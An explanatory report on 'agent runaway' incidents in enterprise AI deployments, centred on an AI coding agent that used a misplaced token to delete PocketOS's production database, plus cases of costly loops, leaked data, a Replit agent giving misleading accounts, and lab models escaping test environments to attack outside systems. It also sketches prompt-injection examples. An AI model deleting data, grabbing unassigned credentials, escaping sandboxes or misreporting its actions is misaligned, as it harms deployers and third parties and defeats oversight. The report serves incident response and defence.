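# Agent runaway in enterprise deployments: detection, containment and accountability between deployer and vendor

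## What counts as an agent runaway, and who is involved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. An agent runaway is an incident in which an agent, without an attacker steering it, acts beyond what the business using it intended or repeats actions out of control. It may delete records the business wanted to keep, email customers nobody meant to contact, or repeat a paid operation thousands of times overnight. Many businesses buy their agents from outside firms, so a runaway often involves at least two companies, the business whose data or money is at stake and the firm that built the agent and may also run it.

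Companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to govern them. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, cites Deloitte figures in which 74% of organisations expect to use agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% claim to have a mature way of governing them.

### How an agent works

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", which is ordinary software that equips the model with tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete a file. The scaffolding sends the model its instructions and a list of available tools, reads the model's output, and runs any tool the model requests. Typical tools are a web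 browser, a command line, a database connection, an email account or a payment service. Most of them need credentials, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that gives software access to a service, with certain permissions and often an expiry time).

The result of each step then goes back to the model, which produces the next request. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a loop of four stages: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the goal is met, a budget runs out or the model refuses to go on. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up on the user's machine. The assistant browses a list, picks a project, downloads it and runs its installation program. If the installation failed, the error message would go back to the model, which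 would produce a workaround that nobody had written down beforehand. A model can also misjudge whether it has met the goal, and if the deployer has set no budget, the loop may carry on.

A chatbot has no such loop of actions. It can give bad advice, but a person has to act on it before anything happens. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, humans set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent carries out actions over time instead of only offering advice or text. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task.

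The difference between an agent and a fixed script matters just as much for incident handling. A script that copies files every night can also go badly wrong, but an engineer can read it and see every step it can take. An agent's steps are generated as it runs. They can also vary between runs on the same request, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out, because model output is partly random and the surrounding data change. Five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote that guidance, so it is the closest thing to a joint official position on the subject. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

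### The parties and their arrangements

Most incidents involve four parties. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent on its own systems or with its customers. The agent vendor builds and sells the agent, and often runs it on its own servers. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent uses. The platform operator runs the service the agent acts on, such as cloud hosting or email.

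One firm can hold several of these roles. When a bank employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, to tidy a mailbox, the bank is the deployer and Microsoft is both agent vendor and platform operator. The model provider can be a different company. FSI CopilotGov, a community project that publishes guidance for financial firms using Copilot, lists Anthropic's Claude in its *Glossary* as a third-party model that customers can use within Copilot where Microsoft enables it, and advises them to review Anthropic's product terms and data commitments separately.

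An agent runaway can also harm people outside all four roles. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, modified the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The gym had not chosen the agent, and the customer who lost a place had no dealings with it. The user was a private person, but a business's agent can harm outsiders in the same way.

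How much a deployer can see and control depends on where the agent runs and who assembled it. There are three common arrangements.

When a vendor hosts an agent inside a business application, as with Copilot, the vendor's servers run the agent's loop and the deployer configures the agent through settings pages. The deployer gets the logs and switches the vendor has chosen to provide.

A vendor's agent can also run on the customer's machines, as many coding assistants do. The program runs on a developer's laptop or a company server and can usually access whatever the person who started it can access, including files unrelated to the task. The customer can kill the program directly, though the model usually runs in the model provider's data centre.

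Finally, a customer can build an agent on a vendor's platform. The customer writes the instructions and connects the tools, and the vendor supplies the underlying system. Microsoft also sells this, through Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. FSI CopilotGov's *M365 Copilot Governance for Financial Services* leaves customer-built agents to a companion framework with its own controls. A customer who builds an agent takes on part of the developer's job, so a design mistake may be the customer's own.

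### Intended, instructed and granted scope

Whether an agent went too far depends on which of three limits it is judged against, and these limits rarely coincide. The intended scope is what the deployer wanted the agent to do. The instructed scope is what the agent's written instructions allow and forbid. The granted scope is what its credentials and tools make technically possible.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler moves its customer list to a new system, and the move creates several hundred duplicate entries. The sales manager wants an agent to remove only these duplicates, and types, "Merge duplicate customer records. Never touch a customer with an open order." The agent's token lets it edit or delete anything in the sales database, including invoices.

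Suppose the agent merges the records of a father and son who share a name and address but have been separate customers for ten years. It has stayed within its permissions and the literal wording of its instructions, but it has gone beyond what the manager wanted. Suppose instead that it merges the record of a customer who has an open order. It has then also broken an explicit instruction, but the database still accepts the request because the token allows it. The instruction is only text that the model takes into account, so it can't block the merge.

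Granted scope tends to be the widest of the three, for mundane reasons. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and evaluates those permissions only when the agent first goes live. Its smaller examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Some agents borrow their user's permissions. According to FSI CopilotGov's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Copilot works entirely within the calling user's existing permissions and has no service account of its own. The agent therefore can't exceed its user's access, but it has all of that access, which is wide if the user is a finance director.

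Agents can also use credentials that nobody meant to give them. John Sotiropoulos co-leads the work on agents at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains that agents often reuse credentials that turn up in their working text, their memory or a tool's output. A deployer who lists only the permissions it deliberately assigned may therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

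### A narrow definition and a broad one

The term "agent runaway" has an established narrow use. The April 2026 version of FSI CopilotGov's *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook* covers runaway as one of five kinds of incident. It sets out how a financial firm should respond when an agent misbehaves in Microsoft 365 Copilot or in Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents. The playbook is a community document, not Microsoft policy. FSI CopilotGov's *Start Here* describes the framework as filling a gap in Microsoft's own documentation and disclaims any legal or regulatory authority.

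| Category in the playbook | What happens | Runaway in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | The agent reaches data outside its approved scope, for instance across an internal information barrier | Yes, if no attacker steered it |
| Unauthorised actions | The agent sends messages or changes records or files without anyone having intended or approved it | Yes, if no attacker steered it |
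| Prompt injection | A malicious or accidental input makes the agent bypass its instructions | Only if the input was accidental |
| Agent runaway | The agent enters a loop, escalation or recursion and produces excessive actions, costs or outputs | Yes, if no attacker set off the loop |
| Multi-agent chain failure | Agents that hand work to one another cause unintended data flows or actions | Yes, if no attacker steered it |

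In the narrow sense, runaway means excessive activity, and FSI CopilotGov lists signals that measure it, such as billing alerts and a high volume of actions in a short time. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a typical case without using the term. A small flaw in the coordinating software causes a group of agents to replan repeatedly and pass ambiguous subtasks among themselves, until the growing number of tool calls strains the system.

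The narrow definition is useful to a team that watches dashboards, but it leaves out some of the worst incidents. An agent may delete a database with a single request, without a loop or a spike in the bill. Under the playbook, the deletion would be classed as an unauthorised action. But the deployer faces much the same questions as in a narrowly defined runaway: how to stop an agent that another firm may be running, what the agent accessed or changed, whether anyone can undo it, and who pays.

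In this report, an agent runaway is any incident in which an agent, without an attacker steering it, acts beyond its intended scope or repeats actions out of control.

Intended scope is a difficult test to apply because it depends partly on what someone had in mind. After the damage, a deployer can describe its intentions more narrowly than it did before, and a vendor has an incentive to cite the written instructions. But the alternatives are worse. Almost nothing would count as a runaway if the test were granted scope, since services mostly refuse requests that an agent's credentials do not cover. Using instructed scope would mean that the case of the merged father and son was not an incident.

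### How OWASP and official bodies name it

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications has no entry called "runaway". The closest is the tenth, "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, associates that entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Its example is an incident at Replit, a company that sells a coding agent. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses about it. No attacker was involved. But the slides, which use the wording of a release candidate, define rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports the entry as "compromised or misaligned". OWASP's category thus includes agents that were attacked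 and agents that were not, and the sources differ on what "rogue" means.

Other OWASP entries cover parts of agent runaway. "Cascading Failures", the eighth entry on the list for agents, covers a single fault that spreads through linked agents. OWASP's older list for language models includes "Excessive Agency", which concerns models that can act through tools, and "Unbounded Consumption", which would cover a costly loop.

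Government bodies separate attacks from other agent failures more clearly. NIST divides the new risks of agent systems into adversarial attacks, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. A NIST news release describes the third category as models taking harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This category nearly matches the broad definition of runaway, but it covers only harm to security, so an agent that sends ten thousand unwanted but harmless emails might not qualify.

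The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the heading "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" and reserve "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, so "rogue agents" means something different there than in OWASP's Replit example. The heading includes specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Their example is an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate applied the same label to the gym booking.

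Searches for official US material now also need the term "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies have used in place of "Artificial Intelligence" since October 2026 under an executive order. The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a set of security controls still in preparation, therefore refers to "SI agents".

### Where runaway ends and other incidents begin

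Prompt injection is the problem most often confused with agent runaway. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it. In Dehghantanha's version of the coding example, the attacker adds a line to the project's description file telling the AI to download and run a malicious program. This is an attack because someone chose the outcome. But an agent can also come across text that wasn't meant for it, such as an old email asking a colleague to clear out a shared folder. If the agent obeys, the mechanism is the same, but there is no attacker. FSI CopilotGov classifies both cases as prompt injection, while under the broad definition the second is a runaway.

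Sometimes only the motive of the person typing separates a runaway from an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. This is an attack through the agent if the insider is malicious, but a runaway with the same result if a well-meaning employee typed the same words to free up disk space. Loops are also ambiguous, since attackers can provoke them to run up a victim's bill. In the first hour of an incident, a deployer often cannot know which kind it has and must stop the agent before finding out.

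In credential theft, a person or program outside the company uses the agent's token. The token presents the same identity to the service as when the agent uses it, but stopping the agent does not stop a thief who has a copy.

A wrong answer is not a runaway, since nothing happens until a person relies on it. The distinction is less clear when the answer goes to another program. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and begin isolating parts of the network, so the company causes its own outage. The difference between doing the assigned job badly and going outside it is also one of degree. If a shop uses an agent to grant refunds and it misjudges one, it has made an error within its scope. If it refunds every order of the past year, few people would call that a misjudgement about refunds. No source offers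 a threshold between the two, and any threshold would depend on the business.

Society-scale loss of control is a different kind of event from a business runaway. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people could regain control only at enormous cost or not at all. In a business runaway, the deployer can normally regain control by cutting off access, even if it never recovers the lost data. But the vocabulary overlaps. In advice republished by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells companies to cover "loss of control" of agents in their incident plans, clearly meaning something a company can handle. Gruetzemacher also notes that the term has no agreed definition, and the mildest measures he proposes for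 accidental cases, such as automatic kill switches and human checkpoints, are ones an ordinary company could install.

### Why runaway needs a class of its own

The case for treating agent runaway as a separate class of incident is that it defeats assumptions behind companies' usual procedures for software faults and security breaches. One could object that a new category only adds paperwork. The Australian Signals Directorate partly leans that way, since it wants organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks and not as a standalone discipline, but a separate class of incident fits inside such a framework. Respondents to NIST's request for information took a middle position. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that fundamental cyber security practices remain relevant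 but need adapting for agents.

Breach procedures are designed for intruders, but a runaway agent is authorised, because the deployer installed it and gave it its credentials. Even guidance written specifically for AI can leave this case out. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident as a compromise "through AI-specific attack vectors", so a company that copied their definition into its incident plan would have no category for reporting an agent that deleted a database unprompted.

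The agent's requests also look valid. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a manipulated chatbot that reveals another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other request that the server answered with a success code. Their example involves an attacker, but the point applies at least as well without one. Equipment that checks whether requests are well formed and properly signed can't detect the harm, because the harm lies in what the request means for the business.

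The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent processes can also run faster than humans can monitor them, and the tools an agent uses may operate outside the part of the system that the deployer monitors. A careless employee with the same permissions would do the same damage more slowly, and would probably pause at some point.

Finally, part of the agent belongs to another company. When an employee causes damage, the employer can suspend the account, read the logs and ask the employee what happened. A vendor-hosted agent may run on the vendor's servers, using a third firm's model and a token that only a fourth firm, which issued it, can cancel. The deployer bears the damage and may be able to switch the agent off, but a supplier may hold the step-by-step record of what the agent did, and that supplier's own liability depends on what the record shows.

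## One runaway step by step: the deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. No attacker took part, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS, the deployer, was using Cursor's AI coding tool with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the agent vendor and Anthropic the model provider. Railway, the cloud hosting company that stored the database, was the platform operator.

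Most of the public record comes from two people with a stake in the matter. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, gave his version in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data were still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on 28 April, after the company had recovered the data. They agree on the command the agent ran but differ on how far a customer could restrict Railway's tokens and on what happened to the backups.

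The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on the Saturday, places it on the previous afternoon and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also give 24 April. Some reports have the date wrong, including Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives it as Friday 25 April, although the 25th was a Saturday.

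### From a staging task to a production deletion

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system where developers try changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail wasn't what the software expected. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's data. A developer would probably have corrected the login detail or asked a colleague for the right one. The deletion was outside the intended scope, because Crane wanted a staging task finished and had not asked the agent to delete anything.

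The deletion arguably fell outside the instructed scope too. Afterwards the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. According to Crane, the rules it cited match both Cursor's documented standing instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. But its purpose clearly covered the deletion, and another rule prohibited guessing. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, though its explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action. Neither rule could block a command, because both were written instructions to the model.

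The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, and it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. Using it to delete storage was again outside the intended scope, but the granted scope allowed it because the agent could read the file and Railway accepted the token.

Anthropic had described similar behavior by Claude Opus 4.6 before the incident, in the system card that reports on the model's testing. An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a credential, found a misplaced token that it knew belonged to another user, and used that instead of asking the employee to log in. In another case, it found a Slack token and posted in a public channel from its user's account.

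In the same document, Anthropic also reports that the model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved risky operations such as deleting data volumes. But a model can improve on average and still occasionally do something disastrous. In separate tests, when the model was given an impossible task in a graphical interface, it often worked around the obstacle without approval, even when its instructions discouraged this.

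The agent used the token to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume that turned out to hold the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. Railway's system found the token valid and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds but doesn't specify from what point he measured. Whatever the starting point, someone watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene.

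The granted scope therefore allowed an act that the deployer's written rules were meant to prevent. The deletion was so damaging because it went through Railway's API, where it took effect immediately and the customer could not undo it. If a person had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway would have scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and let the user cancel it in the meantime, which is known as a soft delete.

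### Railway's four kinds of access

Railway gives programs access in four ways, which differ in how much they can reach.

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace the user belongs to | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace, which holds a team's projects | Automation that a team shares |
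| Project token | One environment in one project, such as staging | Deploying new versions of software |
| OAuth | What the user approves on a consent screen | Outside applications that act for a user |

The token in the file was an account token, the broadest kind. Crane writes that he had no idea it could delete volumes and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. Abdelwahab largely concedes that the design was a problem. He writes that the right level of access existed, but the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

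The layout of the settings helps to explain this. According to Railway's current guide, *Public API*, users create account tokens and workspace tokens on the same page. Choosing a workspace from a menu limits the token to that workspace, while choosing "No workspace" produces a token for the whole account. A user could easily take "No workspace" to mean less access, when it gives the most. Project tokens are on a different page, in each project's settings.

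Crane also wrongly claims that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by environment or resource, so that every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's unlimited powers. The August 2025 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already listed three types of token and warned users not to share the type that reaches all their resources. Crane's complaint that he could not limit a token by operation is better supported. Railway's documentation describes the limits of the three types by where they apply, and none of them is for managing domains only.

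A project token for staging would have saved the database, because it works only in the staging environment. But Crane made his token to manage domains for PocketOS's services. These probably included the live ones, for which he would have needed access to production. It is unclear from Railway's documentation whether a project token for production could also have deleted the production volume.

### Why the backups seemed to vanish

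Crane believed that the same request had destroyed the backups. He blamed Railway for storing them in the volume they were supposed to protect. According to the Railway documentation he quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab gives a different account. Railway customers can schedule backups of their own volumes, and the company separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes an item along with the items that depend on it. He writes that this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the company could still recover the data.

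Crane's belief was reasonable, because the interface and the documentation both indicated a total loss. Abdelwahab does not say whether Railway recovered the data from PocketOS's own backups or from the disaster backups, so it is unclear whether PocketOS's backups survived in usable form.

A Railway customer had raised this weakness on the company's forum before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny pointed out that wiping a volume also removed its backups and asked for a way to protect them. The customer often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the production one by accident. Another user replied that protecting the backups did not seem possible.

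### Two days of outage

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had publicly alerted Abdelwahab and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The company restored it, and its customers could work again, but without any reservations or new accounts from those three months.

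The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories kept by Stripe, a payments company. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane contacted lawyers, and he expected the billing problem alone to take weeks to fix.

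Accounts differ on what Railway first told Crane. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the data. Crane wrote in his own post that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told him whether recovery was possible.

News that the data had been recovered came on Sunday 26 April, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib's (2026) report for ABC News. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, possibly because of a time zone difference. Cooper and Crane both told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back. If that is right, most of the delay came before the restoration started. Crane had first written to Cooper about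 two days earlier, and neither side has explained why the reply took so long.

### Crane's complaints and the replies to them

Crane argues that Cursor advertised protections that did not work. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. He also mentions a bug in Plan Mode, which restricts the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A Cursor employee acknowledged the bug in December 2025. But Crane does not say whether he was using Plan Mode that Friday, or whether he had set the agent to ask before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard failed or was never switched on.

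He considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Besides the tokens and the backups, he objects that the API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation. He wants a check that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they can recover lost data. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems that receive an agent's requests have to enforce the limits.

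Many readers answered that PocketOS had left a powerful token unsecured. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user remarked that customers should be fine as long as they did not keep a production key in a random file. O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* argues more sympathetically that the token was too broad, had not expired, and was on a disk the agent could read. If PocketOS had generated tokens only when it needed them, the agent would have had to ask a person for one, and that person might have noticed what it was about to do.

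This reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Crane's complaints. He did not knowingly store a key that could delete his database, and Railway has admitted that its process made the mistake easy. A narrower token isn't a complete remedy either because, as O'Reilly acknowledges, an agent with limited credentials may look for better ones. This had recently happened to a client of the article's author. The article therefore favours sandboxing, which means running the agent in a restricted space where it can see only some of the user's files, though this also makes the agent less useful.

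O'Reilly disagrees with Crane about confirmation, arguing that APIs exist so that programs can work without a person present, and that customers who want a human check have to build one themselves. Abdelwahab similarly writes that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API carrying out any properly authenticated command. A soft delete largely avoids this conflict, because the script can carry on without waiting and the customer still has two days to notice a mistake.

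### What the companies changed

Railway adopted that solution within days. Volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. The company promised to review how it presents access levels. By August 2026, it was advising developers to choose "the narrowest token that does the job". In his statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions and called an outdated part of the API.

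Some other measures Railway promoted would not have prevented this deletion. Its Guardrails feature lets a team's administrators disable certain actions for other members, but the two restrictions available on 28 April concerned public web addresses and public network connections. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, a connection designed for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and reaches only the projects the user selects. He writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server offers a fixed set of tools. That can only be true of an agent that uses no other connection. PocketOS's agent found a token and called the API directly, and an agent that finds an account token today can still do the same.

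Wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, according to Railway's current documentation, *Backups*. In May 2026, a user asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply explained that Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and emails a link to restore them, but apparently sends no link for wiped ones. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide for users of a common type of database, therefore recommends that customers also export their data regularly and store the copies elsewhere. According to the guide, only these copies survive the deletion of a volume or project.

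Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have commented publicly. ABC News asked both companies for a response and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet had received one by publication. Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from either company after the recovery. It is therefore not publicly known how Cursor's guardrails handled the command, or whether Cursor changed anything as a result.

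### Where someone could have broken the chain

The table lists the steps of the incident in order, along with who could have interrupted it at each one. Being able to prevent a step does not by itself make a company responsible for the loss.

| Point in the chain | What could have stopped the incident or limited the damage | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the credential mismatch | A model more inclined to stop and ask | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through its instructions to the model |
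| The agent prepares a destructive command | A block on the command, or a required human approval | Cursor, by building the check; PocketOS, by switching on any that was available |
| The agent finds the token | Keeping tokens out of files the agent can read, or running the agent in a sandbox | PocketOS; Cursor, by restricting file access by default |
| The token still works | Short-lived tokens, or cancelling the token after the domain work | Railway, by setting expiry times; PocketOS, by cancelling it |
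| The token reaches the production volume | A narrower token, ideally one that can only manage domains | PocketOS, by choosing among the existing types; Railway, by explaining them better and adding limits by operation |
| The API receives the request | A 48-hour soft delete, which Railway has since added | Railway |
| The backups disappear from view | Backups that do not depend on the volume, and a recent copy stored elsewhere | Railway; PocketOS |
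| PocketOS waits to hear about recovery | A published recovery procedure and a quick route to staff who can carry it out | Railway |

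## What recorded runaways look like and what causes them

An agent deleted PocketOS's database with a single unwanted request. Other agents have done damage by repeating a cheap step thousands of times, by revealing information, or by interfering with organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. The causes vary less than the damage. Typically, an agent with more access than its task needs meets an obstacle and tries another way round it, with nothing in place to stop it.

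### Loops and spending

An accounting agent at a global financial services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the case, and Churchill retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). The agent's task was to reconcile anomalies in the company's ledger. It came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed.

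The agent kept trying to correct a record that a well-built process would have set aside for a person. It made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, at a rate of over four a second. Each cost roughly $3, so no single request would have looked alarming. The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

Most of Mandiant's report concerns attackers, but none was involved in the accounting agent case. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news story about the report, features the case in its headline. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

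*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, lists several other expensive loops. In one, an agent that was adding information to a set of records made 2.3 million requests over a weekend and cost $47,000. Each request cost only about two cents, but cheap requests can add up to a large bill when nobody monitors the loop. In a smaller case, a coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a failed step.

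Some of these stories call for caution. Halamish and Tokarev count three separate loops that each ended in a $47,000 bill. Three identical bills would be a remarkable coincidence, so at least two of these may be accounts of the same incident.

### Destructive actions

Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, an incident that OWASP uses as its example of a rogue agent. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent ran a destructive command without permission and gave misleading responses afterwards. A deployer in that position has to establish what happened without relying on the agent's account. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP also catalogues a failure of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, that involved no attacker.

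An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is harder to classify. Halamish and Tokarev cite a press article that linked two AWS disruptions to the company's own AI coding tools, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In one, the agent's solution to a problem was to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment, which caused an outage of about 13 hours that affected the systems that analyse cloud costs.

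Amazon denied that AI had caused this outage and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The two accounts differ partly because Amazon's explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, while the press account concerns why it did so. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon's explanation implies, but might well have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon built the tool, used it and ran the affected service, so it had no other company to dispute the cause with. If three separate firms had held those roles, each would have had a reason to prefer a different explanation.

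Individual users have reported similar losses on GitHub. One wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted large parts of a Windows drive, including user profiles and project files, during about 40 minutes unattended. Halamish and Tokarev include this report in their study, but it is one user's account of an incident on a private computer.

Agents can also exceed a request without destroying anything. Another user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), nearly the whole available balance, to another of the user's accounts. The user had not approved the transfer, and the second account was for trading futures, which carries different risks.

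### Disclosure

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot caused it to summarise emails marked confidential. This could happen even if a customer had labelled its emails correctly, and only Microsoft could repair the fault.

The harm was probably smaller than the description suggests. Copilot works within its user's permissions, so if that limit held, the summaries reached only people who could already open the emails. Even so, a company that labels a message confidential may not want a program to produce a summary that someone can paste elsewhere. The incident counts as a runaway in the broad sense, but an ordinary software fault caused it, and no unusual model behavior was needed.

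Agents inside a company can also show information to the wrong colleagues. Meta confirmed an incident in March 2026 in which an internal AI agent exposed proprietary code and user data to engineers without clearance to see them. Coding agents can also expose credentials. Halamish and Tokarev cite a user report that Claude Code displayed API keys, which give programs access to other services, from local files that the user had not meant to share.

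A disclosure is harder to undo than a deletion. The owner can cancel an exposed key and issue a new one, but can't take back a price list that a competitor has already read.

### Actions against outsiders

The most detailed accounts of agents harming outsiders come from AI laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an internal research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. It said the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (quoted in Wilkinolls, 2026).

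The disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic found a fourth in August and described all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One outside partner had built the evaluations. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

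According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 used that connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other third-party systems. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

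The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access.

All these tests asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which few businesses ask of their agents. Anthropic's next disclosure is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour:

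- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that the owner had restricted by a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

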